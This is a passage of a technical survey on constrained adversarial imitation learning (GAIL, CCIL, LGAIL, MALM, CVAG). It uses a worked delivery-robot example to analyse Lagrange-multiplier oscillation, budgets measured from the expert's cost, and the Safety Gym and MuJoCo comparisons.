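| 10% | 2.197 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

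This movement helps by removing the tie between the routes that a frozen discriminator leaves. With a penalty weight of 0.105, the correct value for a budget of 3, the long route scores higher for a robot that takes the short route 60% of the time, by 0.41 to −0.20. If the robot takes the short route only 10% of the time, the short route scores higher, by 1.15 to 0.20. In both cases, training pushes the robot back towards taking the short route 30% of the time.

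But the push depends on the discriminator's accuracy. If the discriminator still gives the rewards it learned when the robot was at 60%, the robot will keep moving towards the long route after it passes 30%. If the discriminator is untrained and outputs 0.5 everywhere, both routes get the same reward, and any positive λ favours the long route, however close the robot is to its budget.

The reward can also change while the policy is fixed. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), researchers paused the policy of AMP, an adversarial imitator, and kept training its discriminator. They interpreted the high variance in the discriminator's predictions for the fixed policy as a sign of a poor reward. In a constrained learner, such variation would shift the balance between imitation and cost even though the learner's cost had not changed. The multiplier update would respond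 only after the policy had changed enough to alter its cost.

A change in the average reward is less harmful than a change in the differences between rewards. In the training log of *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023), the average adversarial reward fell quickly over the first 1,000 epochs while the robot got better at tracking the demonstrated joint angles. If every run has the same length, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the advantages, so a uniform fall needs no change in λ. But if the differences between rewards double, λ must also double to have the same effect.

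The average reward does matter when a run can end early. Since −log D is positive, GAIL's learner always gains by continuing. Subtracting λc can make a step's total reward negative, and then a fall or crash that ends the run may give a higher return than continuing. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) describes a similar problem with rewards that average zero. Difficult movements earn negative rewards at first, so the policy may try to end the run. Its method adds a penalty for termination.

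### Controlling the reward's scale

The same robotics work used a discriminator with unbounded output, so the imitation reward could have any scale and was hard to combine with other terms. The reward was therefore rescaled to zero mean and unit variance, using running estimates of both.

Rescaling the reward works poorly with a cost penalty because it obscures how far the learner is from the expert. When the delivery robot takes the short route in 79% of runs, it copies the expert almost perfectly, and the two rewards differ by only 0.03. Exact rescaling increases that difference to 2.46. When the robot takes the short route in 30% of runs, it copies the expert poorly, and rescaling increases the difference from 1.05 to 2.18. The rescaled reward therefore gives the near-perfect copy a slightly stronger incentive to change than the poor one, so λ no longer controls the trade-off between closeness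 to the expert and cost.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses other safeguards to train language models adversarially. It clips rewards to a fixed range, takes several discriminator steps for each policy step, and trains the discriminator on both new examples and stored ones from earlier iterations. The extra steps help the discriminator keep up with changes in the policy. The stored examples make it more stable, but part of its training is then on policies the learner no longer uses. Clipping changes the λ at which the routes tie. If the robot's reward were capped at 1, they would tie at 30% when λ is 0.075 instead of 0.105.

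The right λ also depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that research on stability has focused on training the discriminator and neglected this formula. One common alternative to −log D is log(1 − D) − log D, which equals log(ρ_E/ρ) for a fully trained discriminator. With this reward, the λ that holds the robot to a budget of 3 is 0.223, the same as in the exact solution with KL(learner‖expert). A λ that works in one implementation may therefore be wrong by a factor of two in another, even with the same expert, budget and discriminator.

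NEAR avoids the problem by learning a reward function in advance and then keeping it fixed. A fixed reward would turn the loop back into ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. It would also bring back the ties between policies, unless something like an entropy bonus broke them.

### A stated number or the expert's own cost

The designer can choose the budget, as in LGAIL, the stated-budget version of this loop, or take it from the demonstrations, as in CCIL.

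With a stated budget of 3, the robot can never match its expert, so a trained discriminator can tell them apart even at the solution, and λ stays at 0.105. With a budget of 8, set from the expert's own cost, the reward difference disappears as the robot's imitation improves. λ must then also return to zero, because any remaining penalty would drive the robot off the short route.

If the imitator matches the expert perfectly, CCIL's cost constraint is redundant because the expert already meets the limit. The constraint's multiplier can then be zero.

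In the 2023 version of CCIL, Shao and colleagues treat training as a contest in which an adversary chooses a reward and a weight λ on cost to make the learner look worse than the expert. GAIL's theory penalises extreme rewards, which keeps the adversary from exploiting every small difference in a finite set of demonstrations. There is no such penalty on λ, so if the learner's cost exceeds the expert's, the adversary can raise λ without limit and make the learner's loss infinite. If the learner's cost is lower, the adversary's best choice is λ = 0, and if the costs are equal, any value works equally well. CCIL therefore compares the two occupancy measures loosely overall but strictly requires that the learner's cost not exceed the expert's.

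Ho and Ermon describe an older family of methods, apprenticeship learning, which look for a policy at least as good as the expert on every cost function in some class. CCIL's constraint requires this for only one known cost function, and the discriminator handles everything else.

So the constraint acts only on imitation errors that raise the cost. Such errors are common, since GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on all twelve of Shao and colleagues' tasks. The size of an error's cost affects the multiplier update but not the discriminator. If the hazard cost 1,000 instead of 10, λ would rise a hundred times as fast. Papadopoulos and Vouros, whose method does not measure cost, promise only that the learner will be "nearly" as feasible as the expert. Measuring the cost addresses that weakness.

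The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can also raise a learner's cost above the expert's, even with unlimited data. Suppose a careful expert takes the short route in 20% of runs, for an average cost of 2. With β = 0.1, the bonus would lead the best unconstrained learner to take it in about 24% of runs, for an average cost of 2.4. CCIL's constraint brings the rate back to 20%.

The cost penalty cannot make the learner safer than the expert. Suppose the original robot, whose expert has a cost of 8, takes the short route in 60% of runs, for a cost of 6. This is below the limit, so λ falls to zero. The short route then earns a reward of 0.847 and the long one 0.405, so training moves the robot back towards taking the short route in 80% of runs. The same would happen if the operator needed a cost of 3, because training doesn't take that requirement into account.

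The rule has the advantage that the expert's behavior proves the limit can be met, at least by a policy as capable as the expert's, whereas a stated number comes with no such proof. But if the expert never incurs any cost, the measured limit is zero and J_k − J_E can never be negative. λ can then rise during training but never fall, so a single early accident raises it permanently.

The expert's average cost may also differ from the limit the expert was respecting. If a driver may use 3 units of fuel but averages 1, the learner gets a limit of 1. This does not hurt a learner that copies the expert perfectly, but an imperfect learner is penalized for harmless errors that a stated budget of 3 would have allowed.

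### The error in a measured budget

CCIL computes the expert's average cost once, before training, from ten demonstrations. On PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, Shao and colleagues report an expert cost of 51.1 ± 3.36. In the 2023 version, the ± in the table of results is a standard deviation. If it means the same here, the standard error of the average is

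3.36 / √10 ≈ 1.06

The usual 95% interval for ten measurements extends 2.26 standard errors each way, so the expert's true average could plausibly be between 48.7 and 53.5. Budgets are less certain for experts that vary more from run to run.

| Task | Expert's cost | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 63.8 ± 1.08 | 0.34 | 63.0 to 64.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 51.1 ± 3.36 | 1.06 | 48.7 to 53.5 |
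| DoggoGoal1 | 57.9 ± 9.46 | 2.99 | 51.1 to 64.7 |
| Walker2d | 130.1 ± 21.1 | 6.67 | 115.0 to 145.2 |
| Ant | 653.2 ± 78.82 | 24.9 | 597 to 710 |

The error is about 2% of the budget on PointGoal1 and about 5% on DoggoGoal1 and Walker2d. To be 95% sure that the limit is no higher than the expert's true average, a designer would subtract 1.83 standard errors, which would lower the PointGoal1 limit from 51.1 to about 49.2.

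The learner's average cost, J_k, is noisier than the expert's, J_E. Runs in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so a batch of 2,000 steps may hold only two. If the learner's runs vary as much as the expert's, the standard error of J_k on PointGoal1 is about 2.4. Each iteration draws a new error in J_k, so these errors largely average out as λ accumulates, whereas an error in J_E stays the same throughout training. Using a stated budget instead of J_E avoids that fixed error, but the learner's cost is just as hard to measure.

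Collecting more demonstrations would shrink the error in J_E, but the constraint cannot correct it, because the discriminator learns from the same ten runs. Suppose the delivery robot's expert takes the short route 80% of the time but happens to take it in nine of the ten demonstrations. The measured limit is then 9 instead of 8, and the discriminator's target is 90% short runs. A robot that matches this target has a cost of 9, which meets the measured limit. The chance that this expert takes the short route in nine or more of ten runs is 38%.

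## Updating the multiplier: oscillation and its remedies

The update λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d)) moves the multiplier in the right direction but can overshoot, as the delivery robot example shows. The robot's short route costs 10 and its other route costs 0. The expert takes the short route in 80% of runs, the budget is 3, and the correct multiplier with KL(learner‖expert) is λ* ≈ 0.223. Suppose the robot finds its best policy exactly at every λ, which rules out problems from a lagging discriminator or noisy data. Its odds of taking the short route are then 4 exp(−10λ) to 1.

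| Iteration | λ with step 0.05 | Cost | λ with step 0.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 2.47 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 3.00 | 0.400 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 3.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 3.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier settles almost immediately. With a step size of 0.2, the first update raises it to more than four times the right value. The robot then almost stops taking the short route, which leaves it 3 under budget. Two updates then reduce the multiplier to zero, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

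The largest safe step size α depends on how steeply cost falls as λ rises. Near λ*, the robot's cost falls by about 21 for each unit of λ, which is the variance of a run's cost (10² × 0.3 × 0.7). One update therefore turns a small error e in λ into (1 − 21α)e, and the error shrinks only if α is below 2/21, or about 0.095. If the hazard cost 1,000 and the budget were 300, the variance would be 10,000 times larger and the largest safe step 10,000 times smaller, even though the robot's problem would be otherwise unchanged.

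### Averaged policies and final policies

The three policies in the cycle have an average cost of 2.89, which meets the budget. A robot that picked one of them at random before each run would take the short route in 28.9% of runs. Its divergence from the expert would be 0.607, close to the minimum of 0.583 possible within the budget. But a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and deploys the latest policy has a one in three chance of getting the one that costs 8, which copies the over-budget expert exactly.

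Most theoretical guarantees for primal-dual training apply to the random mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* raises two practical objections: the designer must store every policy from training, and the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, so any single policy may violate it badly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that averages hide oscillation, so a good average is weak evidence about the current policy.

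Averaging the multipliers instead of the policies does not solve the problem here. The mean of 0, 1.0 and 0.40 is 0.467, more than twice λ*, and the best policy at that multiplier has a cost of only 0.36. Keeping the best feasible policy seen during training is safer, but in this cycle that policy has a cost of 0.68 and a divergence from the expert of 1.27.

A smaller step size α doesn't always stop the oscillation. Suppose the discriminator is frozen at the solution, where the two routes tie at λ = 0.105. A robot that maximises this fixed reward always takes the short route when λ is lower and the long route when λ is higher. Each short-route policy raises λ by 7α and each long-route policy lowers it by 3α, so in the long run three policies in ten take the short route. The average cost is then exactly 3, as required, but each policy costs either 10 or 0, however small α is.

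### Guarantees for the final policy

The usual remedy for these jumps is an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy unique and lets it change smoothly with the multiplier. In the frozen-discriminator example with a bonus of weight τ, the policy's expected cost changes near the solution at a rate of 21/τ per unit change in the multiplier, so the largest safe step size is 2τ/21. A smaller τ generally distorts the problem less but requires smaller steps, which helps explain why guarantees for the final policy come with slow convergence rates.

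Ding and colleagues proved such guarantees for two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together, with the same step size. The first adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term in λ. The second takes "optimistic" gradient steps, which use the latest gradient as a forecast of the next one. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. Either method can produce a final policy with no violation if the designer tightens the constraint slightly.

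The rates need some care. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the first algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations to bring the shortfall in reward and the violation below ε, and the second one's rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Its own method updates the policy K times for each update of λ. If training begins with an accurate solution for the first λ, the number of evaluations grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

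1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K)

With K = 1, the exponent is 3.5, so halving the error increases the work by a factor of about 11. As K grows, the exponent approaches 2 and the factor approaches 4. Without the accurate start, the exponent for a single policy update is 5 and the factor is 32.

These theorems cover a fixed reward and policies that are either tables of action probabilities or built from linear features. An adversarial imitator has a changing reward and a more complex policy. The theorems also assume suitably small steps. At a step size of 0.2, for example, adding a quadratic term with weight 1 to the robot's dual problem would not stop the cycle, because each update would still multiply a small error by about −3.6.

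### Damping the update

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated updating the multiplier as a control problem. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the budget, which is known in control theory as integral control. The sum grows for as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The large multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit.

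For a policy with a single parameter x, an imitation loss f(x) and an excess cost g(x), gradient training in continuous time obeys

x″ + (f″ + λg″) x′ + α g g′ = 0

where x′ and x″ on the left are the speed and acceleration of x over training, and the primes on f and g are derivatives with respect to x. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget and the bracket supplies the friction, so a loss with little curvature leaves the policy swinging. Stooke and colleagues replaced the multiplier update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

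λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Here Δ is the current excess J − d, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary rule, with K_I as the step size. The proportional term adds damping proportional to (g′)². The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the budget. The integral term is still necessary because λ has to stay positive once the cost is steady at the budget, and the other two terms are zero there.

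Suppose the delivery robot now learns gradually, so that in each iteration its log-odds move a tenth of the way to the best value for the current λ. With K_I = 0.05, the step size that settled quickly before, λ climbs to 0.81 and the cost falls to 0.78, then rises to 4.26 before falling again. Adding K_P = 0.2 damps this oscillation. The cost is under budget by the fourth iteration and never falls below 2.51 as it converges to 3.

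Proportional control damps oscillation when the policy lags behind the multiplier, but it makes the update less stable if the robot re-solves its policy exactly, because the policy then responds immediately and too strongly. In that case, the update is stable only for K_I below about 0.095 − 2K_P, so no positive K_I works when K_P is 0.2.

A quadratic penalty can damp the oscillation. If the robot minimises its Lagrangian plus (c/2)(J − d)², its cost responds less steeply to λ. With c = 0.1 and the step size of 0.2 that caused the cycle, its successive costs are 4.56, 2.41, 3.20 and 2.93, and they settle at 3. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that this older method has a similar damping effect, but prefer theirs because it does not change the policy's objective and because the penalty's curvature can sometimes reduce the damping. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning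 through Diffusion Models?* uses the penalty in an augmented Lagrangian for policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise. It attributes the instability of primal-dual training to a non-convex Lagrangian.

In Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons among hazards, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments under the ordinary rule. Raising K_I removed the swings but lowered the final reward, because noisy cost estimates then made λ jump between extremes. Adding a proportional term with a coefficient of 0.25 or 1 reduced most of the swings to the level of the noise over a wide range of K_I and kept the reward high. They ran each setting four times.

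They also tried rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a given λ always means the same balance between the two. On PointGoal1, learning then went almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. This looks useful for adversarial imitation, where the scale of the reward drifts during training. But in the two-route problem, rescaling removes the natural damping. For any policy that takes the short route in less than 80% of runs, imitation and the cost penalty push the policy in exactly opposite directions. After rescaling, the two are equally strong at λ = 1, so they cancel for every such policy. λ then controls only how fast the policy moves and in which direction, and the proportional term has to supply all the damping.

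### Tests of the update rules

Later comparisons have been less favorable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different safety method, found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary rule even after a lot of tuning. On its Car Goal task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but 1% of its runs had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary rule. On a task with a reaching arm, neither rule converged.

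Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well agents perform with the best fixed λ. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, they trained agents at many fixed values of λ, with ten random seeds each, and picked the value at which the cost met the limit. That value differed from task to task, and the reward fell quickly above it. The ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the two harder ones, Button1 and Push1. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, because the automatic update starts with λ near zero and the agent therefore learns the task first and corrects its cost later. An imitator trained this way would first copy its expert, including any hazardous behavior, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

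They then compared the ordinary rule with a proportional-integral version, using six seeds. The table gives the share of training steps spent above the cost limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Ordinary update | Proportional-integral update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of its settings, but they tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. The lowest positive K_P in the main tests by Stooke and colleagues was 2,500 times larger. If cost exceeds the budget by 25, the integral term adds only 0.0025 to λ per update, so it would need 400 updates to reach 1. The failure on Goal1 may be due more to a slow multiplier than to the PID rule itself.

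Even the ordinary rule needs tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns that a large starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations. Papadopoulos and Vouros report the same sensitivity to the starting value in imitation learning. They expect oscillation to be worse for learners that also maximise entropy, so they put half of the entropy bonus in the task objective and half in the imitation constraint.

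*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the unknown influences on the agent's cost during training and adjusts λ to cancel them. The ordinary and PID rules are, in form, special cases of its update. The paper reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

### Two rules built for imitation

Shao and colleagues proposed two alternatives to CCIL, their basic Lagrangian method. The first, MALM, borrows from meta-gradient methods, which tune an algorithm's own settings by gradient descent. It splits each batch of the learner's data, using 70% for the usual updates of the policy, the discriminator and λ. It then adjusts λ again on the other 30% to reduce an "outer" loss:

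E[ (A_r(s,a) − λ c(s,a))² ]

where A_r is the imitation advantage, as in CCIL. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = E[A_r c] / E[c²]. When every cost is 0 or 1, as in their experiments, this is the average imitation advantage of the steps that incur a cost. The second update thus pulls the price towards what those steps are worth to the imitator.

This loss does not include the budget, which is harmless when the limit is the expert's own cost. A perfect copy of the expert then has no advantages left to gain, so the loss pulls λ to zero, which is the correct value. When the stated budget is below the expert's cost, the two updates work against each other. If both took small steps of equal size, the delivery robot with a budget of 3 would settle at a cost of about 6.1. Using MALM with a stated budget would require changing the outer loss or giving it much less weight.

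The other method, CVAG, has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost in the latest batch is within the limit, the policy update uses only the imitation reward. If the average is over the limit, the update aims only to reduce cost. The learner moves back and forth across the limit, and the cap on each policy change limits how far it swings. With the cap in these experiments, one update could raise the delivery robot's share of short runs from 30% to about 36%, adding roughly 0.65 to its cost.

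CVAG has no multiplier to tune and no accumulated sum to bring back down, but the sign of a noisy cost measurement fully determines which kind of update it makes. A batch holds only about two full-length runs, so a learner near its limit will often get the wrong kind of update. While the learner is over the limit, nothing discourages it from cutting cost in ways the expert never would, such as standing still.

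### The comparison on twelve tasks

Shao and colleagues tested all three methods on six Safety Gym tasks and six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Safety Gym tasks pair each of three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) with two assignments, reaching a goal and pressing a button. MuJoCo's walking and swimming tasks have no built-in costs, so the researchers assigned a cost of 1 to every step on which a quantity such as speed or action size exceeded a threshold. They used ten demonstrations from each expert and ran every method with five random seeds.

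The comparison used four existing methods. Three ignore cost: behaviour cloning, GAIL, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single value function in place of a discriminator and a policy reward. The fourth, LGAIL, by Cheng and colleagues, takes a stated budget, which the experimenters set at 90% of the lowest demonstration cost.

There were three measures, computed from averages over the last 100 iterations of training:

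- Recovered return is the learner's true task reward as a percentage of the expert's.
- Cost violation is the amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's average, or zero if it does not.
- Penalised return combines the two. Its stated formula is R/R_E − 1.2 max(J/J_E − 1, 0), where R and R_E are the learner's and the expert's rewards.

The table shows recovered return followed by cost violation on three contrasting tasks.

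| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 81%, 0 | 54%, 0 | 71%, 393 |
| GAIL | 95%, 7.3 | 74%, 20.6 | 95%, 392 |
| LGAIL | 95%, 9.0 | 72%, 7.3 | 52%, 1.1 |
| CCIL | 94%, 9.6 | 76%, 1.5 | 44%, 0 |
| MALM | 95%, 0 | 67%, 0 | 81%, 0 |
| CVAG | 87%, 0 | 61%, 0 | 53%, 0 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose expert has a cost of 547.5, GAIL recovers 95% of the reward but exceeds the expert's cost by 392. MALM recovers 14 percentage points less reward but has no violation. The trade-off is milder on CarGoal1, where every method without a violation still recovers less reward than GAIL. On PointGoal1, the basic Lagrangian method, CCIL, exceeds the expert's cost by more than GAIL does, even though only CCIL has a cost constraint. MALM removes the violation there with almost no loss of reward.

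Averaging over all twelve tasks gives a more modest picture of the gains.

| Method | Tasks above the expert's cost | Largest violation | Mean recovered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 | 393 | 57% |
| GAIL | 12 | 392 | 83% |
| IQ-Learn | 3 | 417 | 9% |
| LGAIL | 8 | 13.3 | 70% |
| CCIL | 7 | 10.6 | 73% |
| MALM | 6 | 13.3 | 75% |
| CVAG | 5 | 4.7 | 65% |

All four cost-aware methods eliminate the large violations, which is the firmest result of the experiment. The ranking among them is much less certain. MALM's lead over CCIL in recovered return comes entirely from HalfCheetah, and without that task CCIL averages 76% and MALM 75%. CVAG has the fewest violations but also the lowest reward of the four, and it recovers only 6% on DoggoButton1. IQ-Learn stays within the limit on nine tasks mostly because it learns very little.

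Shao and colleagues judge MALM to have the best balance between reward and cost, which penalised return is meant to measure. However, the stated formula for penalised return does not reproduce the published values. For GAIL on HalfCheetah it gives about 0.09, whereas the table lists −5.91. Several other entries, including those for GAIL and behaviour cloning on the Ant task, match exactly if the penalty is 1.2 J/J_E whenever J exceeds J_E, without subtracting 1, though the HalfCheetah entry still does not. Under this second formula, a learner slightly over the limit loses at least 1.2, more than the entire score of a perfect copy, so the score is almost a pass-or-fail test and exaggerates small violations. For example, MALM recovers nearly all of the reward on Hopper but scores 0.75, which is what the formula would give if one seed in five were about 3 units over a limit of 433.6.

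LGAIL's budget was below the cost of every demonstration, yet its final cost exceeded the expert's average on eight tasks. On PointGoal1, the expert's average cost is 51.1, so LGAIL's budget was at most 46. Its final cost was 60.1, which is at least 14 over budget. The published violations measure the excess over the expert's cost, so they understate how far LGAIL exceeded its own budget. LGAIL may also have been over budget on the four tasks where its published violation is zero.

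Because the measures average over the last 100 iterations, they also cannot distinguish a steady learner from an oscillating one. The robot that cycles through costs of 8, 0.00 and 0.68 would have an average of 2.89 and no violation against a limit of 3. Testing the final policies with λ and the discriminator fixed would distinguish the two kinds of learner. None of the three measures directly compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's, either. On Humanoid, GAIL recovers 123% of the expert's reward but exceeds the expert's cost by 74, so it succeeds at the task without closely imitating the expert.

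The comparison provides limited evidence about stated budgets because all the experts learned under a cost constraint, and CCIL, MALM and CVAG used the expert's average cost as the limit. Only LGAIL had to incur a lower cost than its expert, and the experiment tested it with only one budget per task.

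## When the expert exceeds the budget

If a budget is feasible but lower than the expert's cost, the learner has to behave differently from the expert, and the size of the shortfall sets a minimum on how large that difference must be.

### The least possible mismatch

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let μ = (1−γ)ρ be an occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1, and suppose every cost lies between 0 and c_max. The difference in expected cost between expert and learner is then

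J_c(π_E) − J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} ( μ_E(s,a) − μ_π(s,a) ) c(s,a) / (1−γ)

Only the state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner can make this sum positive. Each of them adds at most c_max times the difference in visits, and those differences add up to the total variation distance, TV. A learner within budget has J_c(π) ≤ d, so

TV(μ_π, μ_E) ≥ ( J_c(π_E) − d )(1−γ) / c_max

The delivery robot makes a single choice without discounting, so the factor 1−γ drops out. The expert's average cost is 8, the budget is 3 and the short route costs 10, so the bound is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5. The robot attains this bound by taking the short route in 30% of runs instead of the expert's 80%.

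For example, suppose every hazardous step has the same cost and all other steps have zero cost. If the expert spends 20% of its discounted time in the hazard and the budget allows 5%, the learner must spend at least 15% of its discounted time differently. A very costly action that the expert never takes does not weaken the bound, because c_max can be the highest cost among the state-action pairs the expert visits.

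A learner can attain the bound only by moving visits from the costliest state-action pairs to zero-cost ones and leaving all other visits unchanged. With the middle route introduced earlier, which has a cost of 4, the expert's cost is 8.4 and the bound is 0.54. Moving 54% of runs from the short route to the long one attains this bound. The two KL solutions also change how often the robot takes the middle route, so they are slightly further from the expert, at 0.57 and 0.55.

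The bound also affects how to interpret the discriminator's accuracy. GAIL normally succeeds when the discriminator can no longer tell the learner from the expert. Given equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible discriminator is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is at least 75% for a delivery robot within its budget. An accuracy near 50% would therefore mean that the discriminator is poor or the robot is over budget.

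### The standing conflict in training

GAIL's reward, −log D, is highest for state-action pairs that the learner visits much less often than the expert. When the expert exceeds the budget, the learner has to visit costly pairs less often than the expert does, so the discriminator tends to reward those pairs most, while the multiplier λ penalizes them. At the delivery robot's solution, the reward and the penalty exactly cancel. The table shows the advantages that the policy learns from, with λ at 0.105.

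| Route | Imitation advantage A_r | Cost advantage A_c | λA_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.734 | 7 | 0.734 |
| Long | −0.314 | −3 | −0.314 |

This balance makes an over-budget expert harder to learn from. Suppose the discriminator overestimates the difference in reward between the routes by 10%. With a budget of 8, the robot can copy its expert, so there is no difference in reward and the error has no effect. If the budget is 3, the error makes the short route look better, and the robot takes it too often until λ rises to about 0.115.

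Tighter budgets make the conflict worse. With a budget of 0.1, the robot may take the short route once in a hundred runs, and a fully trained discriminator then gives that route a reward of 4.39. With a budget of 0.01, the reward rises to 6.69, and λ has to rise from 0.42 to 0.65 to offset it. The discriminator's largest reward is also its least reliable, because a learner that rarely enters the hazard provides little data about it.

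The conflict arises because the discriminator compares the learner with a target that exceeds the budget. Reweighting the demonstrations by exp(−λc), as in the robot's exact solution, would replace that target with one that stays within the budget.

### A close imitator that fails the task

Even if training finds the permitted policy closest to the expert's, that policy may be useless. Suppose a corridor has ten cells. Each run starts at a doorway and lasts ten moves, and the comparison counts the cell the agent occupies after each move. The expert walks through cells 1 to 10 in order, one per move. Cells 6 to 9 are hazardous and cost 1 each, cell 10 is the goal, and the budget is zero. A safe detour leads from the doorway to the goal, but it takes all ten moves.

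A learner that walks to cell 5 and stops there spends six of its ten moves in that cell. It shares one visit to each of cells 1 to 5 with the expert, so its distance from the expert is 0.5. A learner that takes the detour shares only the visit to the goal, so its distance is 0.9. The learner that never reaches the goal therefore scores better under state matching than the one that always does.

This compares only two policies, and a mixture can be closer to the expert than either. If the learner takes the detour in half its runs and in the other half spends two moves in each of cells 1 to 5, its distance is 0.45, but it still fails in half its runs. A looser budget doesn't necessarily help either. With a budget of 1, the learner can copy the expert in a quarter of runs and stop at cell 5 in the others. This lowers the distance to 0.375, but the learner reaches the goal in only a quarter of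 runs.

The goal accounts for one in ten of the expert's visits, so the divergence gives it only a tenth of the weight, even though the purpose of the other nine visits is to reach it. An adversarial learner also receives almost no reward along the detour, because the expert never visits those cells and the discriminator easily identifies them as the learner's. The incentive to take the detour therefore has to come entirely from its last step.

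Constrained agents sometimes meet a budget by doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents to drive in FormulaOne, a simulated racing task in which cost depends on the distance travelled. One set of five training runs averaged a cost of 22.5, and four of the five met the budget, but the cars made negligible forward progress. Judged by cost alone, these agents would have looked safe. Tetteh and Fleming call low cost with almost no task reward "degenerate behaviour". The agents failed to learn the task even though they had a reward for driving, so the cause was different from the one in the corridor.

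### LGAIL and the stated budget

LGAIL, the stated-budget version of the adversarial training loop, targets this problem most directly. Cheng and colleagues argue that most safe imitation methods learn policies similar to the expert's, so these methods may fail when an application needs a different safety constraint. LGAIL's two stages are the discriminator update and the policy update under λ.

Cheng and colleagues analyse the method's convergence and safety and conclude that it can adapt to a prescribed constraint. They also report that experiments in Safety Gym support its effectiveness. Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Towards Viable Imitation Learning* (2023), describes a two-stage Lagrange-multiplier method whose policies satisfy the prescribed constraint "with a theoretical guarantee".

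A learner can satisfy its cost constraint without being useful, as the one that stops at cell 5 does. No method that guarantees safety can also guarantee a faithful copy of the expert, because the mismatch bound applies to every method.

The twelve-task comparison by Shao and colleagues tested LGAIL on only a mild version of the over-budget problem. For runs of 1,000 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, the mismatch bound at LGAIL's limit is only about 0.06 on HalfCheetah and 0.01 on PointGoal1. The bound alone cannot explain why LGAIL recovered so much less reward than GAIL on HalfCheetah (52% against 95%). Either a lower-cost gait is much harder to reach than the bound suggests, or training failed to find one.

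LGAIL had no reported violations on four of the tasks. It recovered 77% of the reward on Ant and 86% on Humanoid, so its low cost on those two did not come from abandoning the task. On the two tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, it recovered 25% and 14%, compared with GAIL's 45% and 41%, so some of its low cost there may be because the robot did less.

### Discarding the costly demonstrations

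Discarding costly demonstrations and imitating the rest can meet the budget, but it can also move the robot further from the expert than necessary. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 demonstrations, of which 80 take the costly short route. If the designer discards all 80, the robot always takes the long route. Its cost is 0, which leaves the whole budget unused, and its distance from the expert is 0.8, although the budget requires only 0.5.

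A better option is to keep eight randomly chosen short runs and the 20 long ones. A policy that copies those 28 runs would take the short route 29% of the time, at a cost of 2.9. This is almost exactly the reweighted solution, but it doesn't require tuning a multiplier or using a discriminator whose objective conflicts with the budget. The drawback is that it discards 72 demonstrations.

Discarding over-budget demonstrations works only if the expert sometimes completes the task within the budget. In the corridor, every demonstration crosses the hazard, so none would remain. Shao and colleagues' HalfCheetah expert has an average cost of 547.5 with a standard deviation of 8.1, so a budget of 500 would almost certainly leave no data either. Their Walker2d expert varies more, at 130.1 ± 21.1, and a budget of 120 might leave about three of the ten runs. LGAIL's limit is below the cost of every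 demonstration, so discarding would again leave nothing.

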